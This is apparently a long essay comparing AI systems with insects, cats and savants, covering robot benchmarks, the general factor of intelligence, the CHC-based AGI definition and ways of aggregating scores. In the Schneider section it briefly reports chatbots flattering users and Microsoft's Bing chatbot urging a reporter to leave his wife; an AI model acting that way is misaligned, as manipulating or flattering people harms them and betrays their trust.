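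The fruit fly's wiring diagram, published in 2024, made a more literal copy possible. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the entire brain. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals, fires when the total passes a threshold and otherwise drifts back to rest. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the sending neuron releases determines whether its signal excites or inhibits. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, this activated the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Switching on touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae activated the circuit for grooming the antennae. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and confirmed predictions by activating those neurons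 with light in living flies.

This is impressive, given that nobody had tuned the connections to produce these results, but the simulation leaves out a great deal. All its neurons follow the same equations and are silent until something stimulates them. The connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. It also has no hormones, hunger or body. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed body in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025) that walks and flies realistically. However, an ordinary trained neural network controls it instead of the fly's own circuits.

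In March 2026 the company Eon Systems combined the two approaches and showed a simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding under the control of the wiring-diagram model. A small number of the model's output neurons selected and steered the movements, while separately built controllers computed the leg movements. The demonstration did not include courtship, learning a smell or finding the way home.

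Models of single abilities have similar limits. A recent model of how bees recognise patterns depends on scanning them in flight, and without scanning it chose correctly only 60% of the time. Yale Scientific notes that real bees make far more complex manoeuvres than the model does, and adapt them to the situation. So no one has yet built an artificial insect, although several of the parts now work.

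### Robots in late 2026

Until recently, robots that could do more than one job relied on specialised models, whose development Williams (2026) traces in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In 2022 Google used a language model to split a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to carry out each step. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model took a camera image and an instruction and directly output the position and rotation of the gripper. Such systems are called vision-language-action models. The largest version of this first one could issue only one to three commands a second.

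Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), is a current model of this kind. It controlled humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with a 96% success rate, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. A 4% failure rate would also be high for a factory that handles thousands of parts a day.

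Away from the factory, results vary a lot by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and took down a hanging mug in 75%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. The previous model had scored zero on both the lid and the sweeping.

Surprisingly, general-purpose language models could do this sort of work too. Brooks had dismissed the idea, saying in an interview quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and users soon found that it could direct a robot arm by specifying the exact positions of the gripper.

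Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models' control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

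Success varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart or walking to a goal, and these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Walking, which took Brooks 57 programs in 1989, is now one of the easy tasks. Handling soft or awkward objects in tight spaces is still hard.

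Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

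Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one ranking. In November, language models took the first two places, ahead of every specialised robot model. However, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. The higher figure projects a year from only three months of progress, so the lower one deserves equal attention.

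These results show that a model trained largely on text and images can acquire a good deal of physical skill, but they do not clearly refute Brooks. GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than its programming ability would predict, and Playground suspects that the laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, the skill did not come from language alone. Performance also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

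Speed is a bigger problem. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, and quotes the Yale researcher Haoxiang You as saying it was "not very useful" yet. A cockroach starts to turn away from a puff of air within about a twentieth of a second. The insect in Kaku's example, which flees across the kitchen table, would still react faster than a robot that waited for a language model's output.

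By 2020, machines had overtaken the cockroach at one behaviour, dodging. In *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras* (2020), Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza described a drone that dodged a ball thrown at it. Its camera reported only changes in brightness, which let the drone detect the ball and react in 3.5 milliseconds. But an insect combines fast reflexes, navigation and the ability to learn in one body, and it finds its own food.

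### On the road and in unfamiliar homes

Driverless cars are the best evidence that a machine can perceive and move safely among people. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees did the study. Serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure is based on very few of them, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

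Waymo's cars drive in cities that the company has mapped in detail, and they can get advice from remote workers. Although they perform well on average, they make mistakes that few experienced drivers would. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company had to recall its software. That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the street.

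A home is harder for a robot than a road in one respect, because it has no lane markings or traffic rules and every kitchen is different. For *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a wheeled robot with two arms partly on data from about 100 homes and other locations, then told it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The robot put dishes in the sink and made beds, but slowly and with frequent errors. It did better in new homes when the training data covered more homes, so varied experience seems to matter a good deal.

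Robots have learned single chores faster than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of everyday challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" simple grippers guided by cameras. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. The robots learned to do both from video, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. This is little evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar home, where nobody has given hundreds of demonstrations. When the company 1X offered its household robot NEO for $20,000 in October 2025, an employee could put on a headset and remotely steer it through chores it could not do on its own.

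### The house cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compares AI with cats rather than insects. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that debate about AI's risk to human existence was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In May 2024 he wrote on X that we first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He was still making the comparison in July 2026.

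LeCun argues that a cat understands the physical world. It can predict what will happen when it jumps, plan a route along the furniture and learn from a few attempts, all without language. He thinks predicting text cannot give a machine this kind of understanding, and he has proposed a different design.

The usual reply is that the comparison with cats leaves out everything machines do with language and symbols. No cat can write a program, translate a letter or prove a theorem. If "smarter" means better across the whole range of cognitive tasks, a language model of 2023 was already ahead of a cat on most of them, and the only way to rank it lower is to count only the tasks cats are good at. Like the insect comparison, this one ranks minds on a single scale, with cats a little above insects.

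LeCun can fairly answer that he was talking about learning and physical understanding, and the reply does not refute him on either. The evidence supported him when he first made the comparison, but it supports him less now. A model that can work out from a camera image how to tie a knot, or play a new melody on a toy piano with a robot's hands after five practice sessions, has at least some of the understanding he said was missing. But a cat does not need half an hour to complete a difficult movement, and it can cope in a house it has never been in.

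## Savant syndrome and the uneven abilities of machines

The savant comparison starts from people rather than animals, so to judge it we need to know what savants are actually like.

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which someone with a developmental disability or a brain injury has a skill far above their general level of functioning. The physician John Langdon Down described ten cases in 1887, including a boy who had memorised a history of the Roman Empire and could recite it forwards or backwards. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who spent decades studying the condition, divides savants into three groups in *Savant Syndrome* (2013). Most have "splinter skills", such as knowing bus timetables or number plates by heart. "Talented" savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that stands out even among their peers. "Prodigious" savants, who are extremely rare, are so good that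 people would call them geniuses if they had no disability.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common savant syndrome is, because estimates depend heavily on what counts as a savant skill. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) trace the usual estimate, one in ten autistic people, to a 1978 survey in which the parents of 531 out of 5,400 autistic children reported special abilities. A Finnish survey of institutions in 2000 found 45 savants among 31,300 patients and residents, or about 1.4 in a thousand. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, found a special skill in 62.6% of 254 autistic people. They counted any skill that parents rated above both the person's own general level and what was normal for their age, even if the person had since lost it.

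Treffert and Rebedew also compiled a registry of 319 savants. Among those who had the syndrome from birth or early childhood, 75% had an autism-related condition, and 55% had only one special skill. The main skill was music in 25% of cases, memory in 20%, art in 19% and mathematics in 11%. Calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any given date) was the main skill in only 5%. In the Finnish survey, 62% of savants could do it and only 7% had musical skills. The registry counted only each person's main skill, which explains part of the gap. But it also drew its cases from letters, websites and media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a gifted pianist than a calendar calculator. Nobody formally checked the reports, and a few listed extrasensory perception as the skill.

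### Kim Peek

The American Kim Peek (1951–2009) inspired the main character of the film *Rain Man*. Treffert and Christensen reported in their 2005 Scientific American article, *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, that he had learned 9,000 books by heart and could read a page in eight to ten seconds. He read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in 85 minutes. Four months later, he could name its Russian radio operator, identify the page that described him and quote several passages word for word.

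Yet Peek could not button his own clothes or handle daily tasks, Scientific American reported after his death. He also had trouble with abstraction. When someone told him as a child to lower his voice, he slumped in his chair to bring his voice box nearer the floor. Brain scans showed a malformed cerebellum, which may explain his poor coordination, and no corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that normally connects the two halves of the brain.

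### What causes savant skills

Researchers have not agreed on what causes savant syndrome. Treffert proposes that damage to one part of the brain, often in the left half, leads other areas to take over and releases abilities that the damaged part had been suppressing. The best evidence for this comes from people who acquire savant skills late. In the 1990s, Miller and colleagues described twelve patients with frontotemporal dementia who developed exceptional artistic or musical skills, and scans showed poor function at the front of the left temporal lobe. Treffert also believes that savants inherit some of their knowledge, because many can calculate dates without having studied the calendar. This is much less convincing, because the calendar follows simple patterns that a child who spends hours looking at one may pick up without formal lessons.

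Other theories emphasise practice. One proposes that autistic people who take little interest in social life have more time for their talents, and another that savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, compared 44 autistic savants with 36 autistic people without such skills and 31 non-autistic people. The savants reported more obsessional behaviour than the other autistic group, greater sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, and a stronger drive to analyse rules and patterns. They also approached calendar calculation differently when all three groups were taught it. These results suggest that practice matters but is not the whole explanation. However, the savants were volunteers who rated their own talents and filled in questionnaires about themselves, and the study cannot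 show whether the obsessive habits came before the skills.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Like Peek, a language model can reproduce or summarise a huge amount of text, but may also make mistakes that a child would not. Treffert describes savants' memory as "very narrow but exceedingly deep", and the second half of that description suits a language model well.

Savants can be creative, but people who call a machine a savant often mean that it can only copy, which is unfair to savants. Treffert wrote in 1988 that savants were not very creative, but later retracted the claim. He had followed the blind pianist Leslie Lemke, who at 14 played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once on television. Over the years, Lemke began to improvise on what he heard, and eventually he composed his own pieces. In a 1987 study, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 scored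 higher on tests of musical inventiveness than six children with two years of musical training.

The analogy fails for everything a savant shares with other people. Peek had a body, however clumsy, and he perceived rooms, faces and voices in the ordinary way. He could also discuss a novel four months after reading it, whereas a language model normally loses a text it was given when the session ends. The gaps have different causes too. A savant's difficulties come from a disability or injury, and doctors can recognise them because they know what most people can do. A language model has not lost any normal abilities, and its gaps come from its design and training. The analogy therefore describes a pattern of performance but does not help explain it or predict how it will change.

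### The general factor in people

Savants seem surprising because people's mental abilities are usually correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. He attributed this to a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

To measure the general factor of intelligence, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in the scores. General factors calculated from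 different sets of tests are almost the same, with correlations above 0.95.

Psychologists disagree about what produces the factor. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes. If two tests share some of these processes, their scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. Under either Thomson's theory or this one, *g* is a useful summary of a person's scores but does not cause them.

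Treffert argues that savants are strong evidence for several separate intelligences. They do rule out the idea that a single capacity controls everything a person can do. But abilities can still tend to correlate across a whole population, because such a tendency allows for exceptions and savants are too rare to affect the correlations much.

### The same test applied to AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on machines by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac did this for 591 language models and 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Models with more weights scored higher on the factor, though with diminishing returns. Ilić and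 Gignac called the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and they found little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a later analysis of 156 models and 10 benchmarks, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Its less flattering conclusion was that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. An early study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues (2023) had given a weaker result. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it found an average correlation of 0.56 and three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human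 abilities, but AI researchers have no equivalent set.

Progress over time could also make the scores correlate. Developers try to improve everything at once, so a model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 on almost any benchmark. Krakauer tested this with 19 models scored on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, the factor still accounted for 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the correlation.

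The factor may also be getting weaker. On four of these benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer thinks AI abilities are becoming more varied, but he treats the result as provisional because the later group contained only four models.

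Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why one factor dominates benchmark scores. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce the same correlations. A second, smaller factor slightly supports the contingent explanation. It separated Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from OpenAI's models of the period. This matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, though the factor was only borderline significant.

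### How a general factor can hide a weakness

Even a perfect general factor would not rule out a weakness that all the models share. In an invented example, four models take four tests, each marked out of 100, and nearly every adult would score above 90 on the last one.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Programming | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 35 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 4 |
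| C | 75 | 70 | 65 | 6 |
| D | 90 | 85 | 80 | 8 |

Each column rises in equal steps, so every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variance. Model D scores highest on every test, including clock reading, but it still misreads 92 out of 100 clocks.

The correlation does not show this because the calculation subtracts each column's average from its scores and then divides by the column's standard deviation. Model D's 85 in mathematics and its 8 in clock reading are both 1.34 standard deviations above their column averages, so the calculation treats them as equal. If all four models had scored zero on clock reading, that column's standard deviation would have been zero, and the researcher would have had to leave the column out of the analysis.

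In people, the general factor *g* measures how individuals differ, so it leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a kitchen or remembering yesterday. A strong general factor among AI models is therefore no evidence that they have these ordinary abilities.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Susan Schneider (2024) calls a system with this mixture of abilities a "savant system". She distinguishes it from "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks would be indistinguishable from a normal person's. She considers chatbots such as ChatGPT general because they can combine information across subjects and across text, images and sound. They can also write ten pages in seconds, which no person can. Yet they invent facts, flatter their users, reproduce biases and sometimes behave erratically, as in 2023, when Microsoft's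 Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife.

Schneider argues that a chatbot with these defects fixed would still not be a strict AGI, because its makers would also have to remove its superhuman skills, and they have no reason to. AI could therefore go from a savant system to a superintelligence, better than people at everything, without passing through a humanlike stage, so people who wait for a humanlike machine as a warning might wait too long.

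This warning is sensible, but the category is so wide that it includes both ChatGPT in 2023 and a hypothetical future system that beats everyone at everything except folding laundry.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's category in their case against ranking minds on a single scale. They add that "human-level" is a poor standard because it shifts and favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People treated chess as a high point of intellect until machines mastered it. People also have a tiny working memory and do arithmetic slowly, but they do not usually count this against their own general intelligence. An IQ test does not solve the problem, because its puzzles at best correlate with wider abilities in humans, and a machine may solve them without having those abilities.

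Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example is image recognition. An attacker can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that programs that make these errors are responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, yet nobody concludes from them that people lack intelligence.

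This is why they don't treat one foolish error as disproof of a machine's general intelligence, or a high score in one field as proof of it.

Both rules are sound, but they do not make every ranking arbitrary. A system that beats another at every task will rank higher under any reasonable weighting of the tasks, and a new language model often comes close to beating one from three years earlier at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, and among language models they correlate strongly. Their argument works best for comparisons between a machine and a person, because the two have different strengths. A foolish error can still be a good reason not to trust a system with a particular job, such as prescribing two drugs that it confuses, whatever the error implies about its intelligence.

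### Mitchell's explanation of jaggedness

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute discusses this unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In one of her examples, a school problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to a set of school problems, every model they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did substantially worse.

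Mitchell attributes the unevenness to how language models learn. They start by predicting the next word in text that people have written. A child, by contrast, seeks out information, intervenes in the world to see what happens, and cares about the result. A language model has no body, sense of self or desires. Mitchell grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the world, but she concludes from the models' bizarre errors that any picture they form of it is unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

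She contrasts models with people, in whom one skill often predicts similar skills. In the studies of the general factor, benchmark scores predict each other at least as well across models as mental test scores do across people. This seems to contradict her, but those studies compare average scores on whole benchmarks, while jaggedness often appears between two similar questions, so a model could score highest on every benchmark and still miss the question about the kiwis.

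The breadth of the 2026 models is a harder test of her explanation. Some apparent breadth may come from memorised answers. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Memorisation cannot explain how AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, because there were no solutions to memorise. Developers also train today's models on tasks in which the models act, observe the result and receive a reward, so they are more than passive predictors of text.

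Controlling a robot is the most direct test of Mitchell's explanation, because it would seem to require experience of having a body. GPT-6.2 Astra learned to tie a knot with a robot's arms, although it had no childhood or desires. But language models are still slow and unreliable at handling everyday objects, roughly as we would expect from Mitchell's explanation.

A simpler explanation is that models are weak wherever their training was limited. School problems rarely include numbers that pupils should ignore, so a model may learn to use every number it is given. Training on more varied problems would be enough to prevent that mistake, even for a model without arms and hands. On this view, developers can close each gap with the right training, while Mitchell's explanation implies that some gaps will remain until machines learn more as children do. The rapid gains of 2026 favour the simpler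 explanation for individual gaps. But if developers have to find and close the gaps one by one, Sutskever's complaint still applies, because a person with the same skills would not need separate practice for each.

### Whether "savant" still fits

Some human savants excel in more than one field. In the registry, 45% had several skills, and Treffert's 2009 review, *The savant syndrome*, credits Peek with encyclopaedic knowledge of fourteen subjects. An AI system can therefore be a savant without being as narrow as Deep Blue.

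Even so, a language model of 2026 differs from Peek in the pattern of its abilities as well as the number of its subjects. Treffert describes a savant's skill as an island that stands out against overall limitations. In text work, the model has the opposite profile, with expert performance in dozens of fields and scattered failures among them. It looks more like a savant once we include tasks outside text. The weaknesses Todd listed in early 2026 include tasks most adults do without special training, such as finding one's way by sight.

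In Schneider's sense, these models will remain savant systems until they have no serious weaknesses. But people can no longer infer from the word that a machine which excels at one thing will be helpless at the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that the savant stereotype has long distorted how others see autistic people, most of whom, by the usual estimate, have no savant skills. They cite Joseph Straus, who would rather treat extraordinary skills as part of normal human variation than as one half of a medical condition. "Jagged" describes the same unevenness in a machine without suggesting either a single talent or a disability.

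## Scores on human ability tests and on easy questions

Ordinary benchmarks can hide weaknesses that all models share, and researchers have looked for them in two ways. Some take a list of human mental abilities from psychology and test a model on each one. Others collect questions that people find easy and check whether a model gets them right every time.

### Ten domains of human ability

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors took the first approach in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They measure AI against a well-educated adult and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, developed by the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Like the general factor, the theory comes from correlations between people's test scores. People who know many words usually know many facts too, but are less reliably good at rotating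 shapes in their heads, so CHC treats knowledge and visual processing as separate broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes CHC's three levels, with the general factor at the top, the broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, openly or not. Some critics of the theory doubt that these tests can measure the broad abilities separately from the general factor. The theory could also miss abilities that nearly everyone has, as the general factor does.

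One standard version of CHC lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors left those out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, and arranged most of the rest into ten domains. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
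| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
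| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 earned full or nearly full marks in the three domains that schools teach most directly, but scored much lower in the others. In visual processing, it earned half the points for interpreting images and none for reasoning about them. In the speed domain, it earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for reaction time or moving a mouse pointer. It also failed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out an unstated sorting rule using only feedback of "right" or "wrong".

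GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for storing long-term memories. To earn these points, a model has to remember something after a delay, such as the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. GPT-5 could not do this because using a model does not change its weights. Developers work around the problem with very large context windows, which can hold a program's entire code. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one domain hides a weakness in another. A large window is expensive to use and is not enough for a job that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

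Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident but made-up answers. One example question is about the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in a South African campaign that never took place. Letting a model search the web reduces such errors but does not make the model's own recall more accurate.

### What the totals leave out

The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Developers therefore cannot train a model on the exact questions, but two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, which stops developers from choosing the favourable ones afterwards. It objects that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt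 it at every step.

The human standard is also somewhat hypothetical. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which is more than a university degree guarantees. The paper reports no scores for actual people, so we don't know what a typical graduate would get.

The totals are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, used the same scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to do better, especially on memory, but gave no number. Even an updated total would miss much of the progress since then. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so a later model can't score higher there even if it proves a theorem nobody could prove before.

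The definition could not settle an argument that broke out in September 2026, because there were no newer scores. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Huang had named no definition or test, that researchers have no generally accepted test, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities they have proposed. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the CHC definition, gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a forecast first published in Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025).

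### How to add up the scores

Adding ten scores of up to 10 points gives the same result as averaging ten percentages, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 81%, while its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%.

Arithmetic mean = (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81

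Geometric mean = (90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

By the first measure this system is four fifths of the way to AGI, and by the second it has not started.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues for a stricter measure than the arithmetic mean, because abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning uses working memory, and the weakest essential part of a complex system can limit the whole. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept much of this. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst component, warn that a total of 90% would be misleading for a system with no memory storage, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

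Fourati combines the scores s₁ to s₁₀ with a formula whose strictness depends on a number p:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 24%. (His starting total for GPT-5 was 58%, a point above the figure in the current version of the definition.)

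These numbers depend heavily on the arbitrary value used to replace a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A hundredth would have given about 39%, and a billionth about 8%, even though no memory test could distinguish a billionth from a millionth.

The geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements in very low scores. If the system in the example raised its memory score from 0% to 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 81 to 81.1, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 57. Fourati points out that his totals are close to the two models' scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks, but percentages on different tests are not in the same unit, so this may be a coincidence.

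Severe amnesia is hard to score whether the domains are added or multiplied. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. Multiplying his domain scores would put his general intelligence near zero, which is plainly wrong. But a total of 90% would not reflect that he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. No formula for the total solves this problem, but a list of the ten scores shows the memory deficit immediately.

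### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their framework, dated March 2026, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, and would instead measure it across all ten faculties.

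The evaluation has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who represent the population in other respects.
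3. Work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and show the ten percentages side by side.

A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some ordinary situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to investigate further before drawing conclusions.

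This plan fixes the main weakness of the CHC definition because real people set the standard, but it has not yet been carried out. The profiles in the paper are of invented systems, and good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. No one has shown how well each faculty predicts performance in practical work. Tools are a problem here too, because if a system may search the web during a memory test, the test measures only how well it searches.

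### Easy questions, asked again and again

Researchers at Google, including Burnell, have also tried the second approach. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model look absurd when it fails. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard expert questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

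The researchers first collected embarrassing AI mistakes that people had posted on social media and sorted them by the skill involved. They then wrote new "seed" questions and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. For every seed they wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the same logic. At least one model also had to get each variant wrong at least once. Four people then answered each seed, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them got right. After a further check for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, 136 families of four prompts remained, or 544 prompts. More than half of the prompts include an image.

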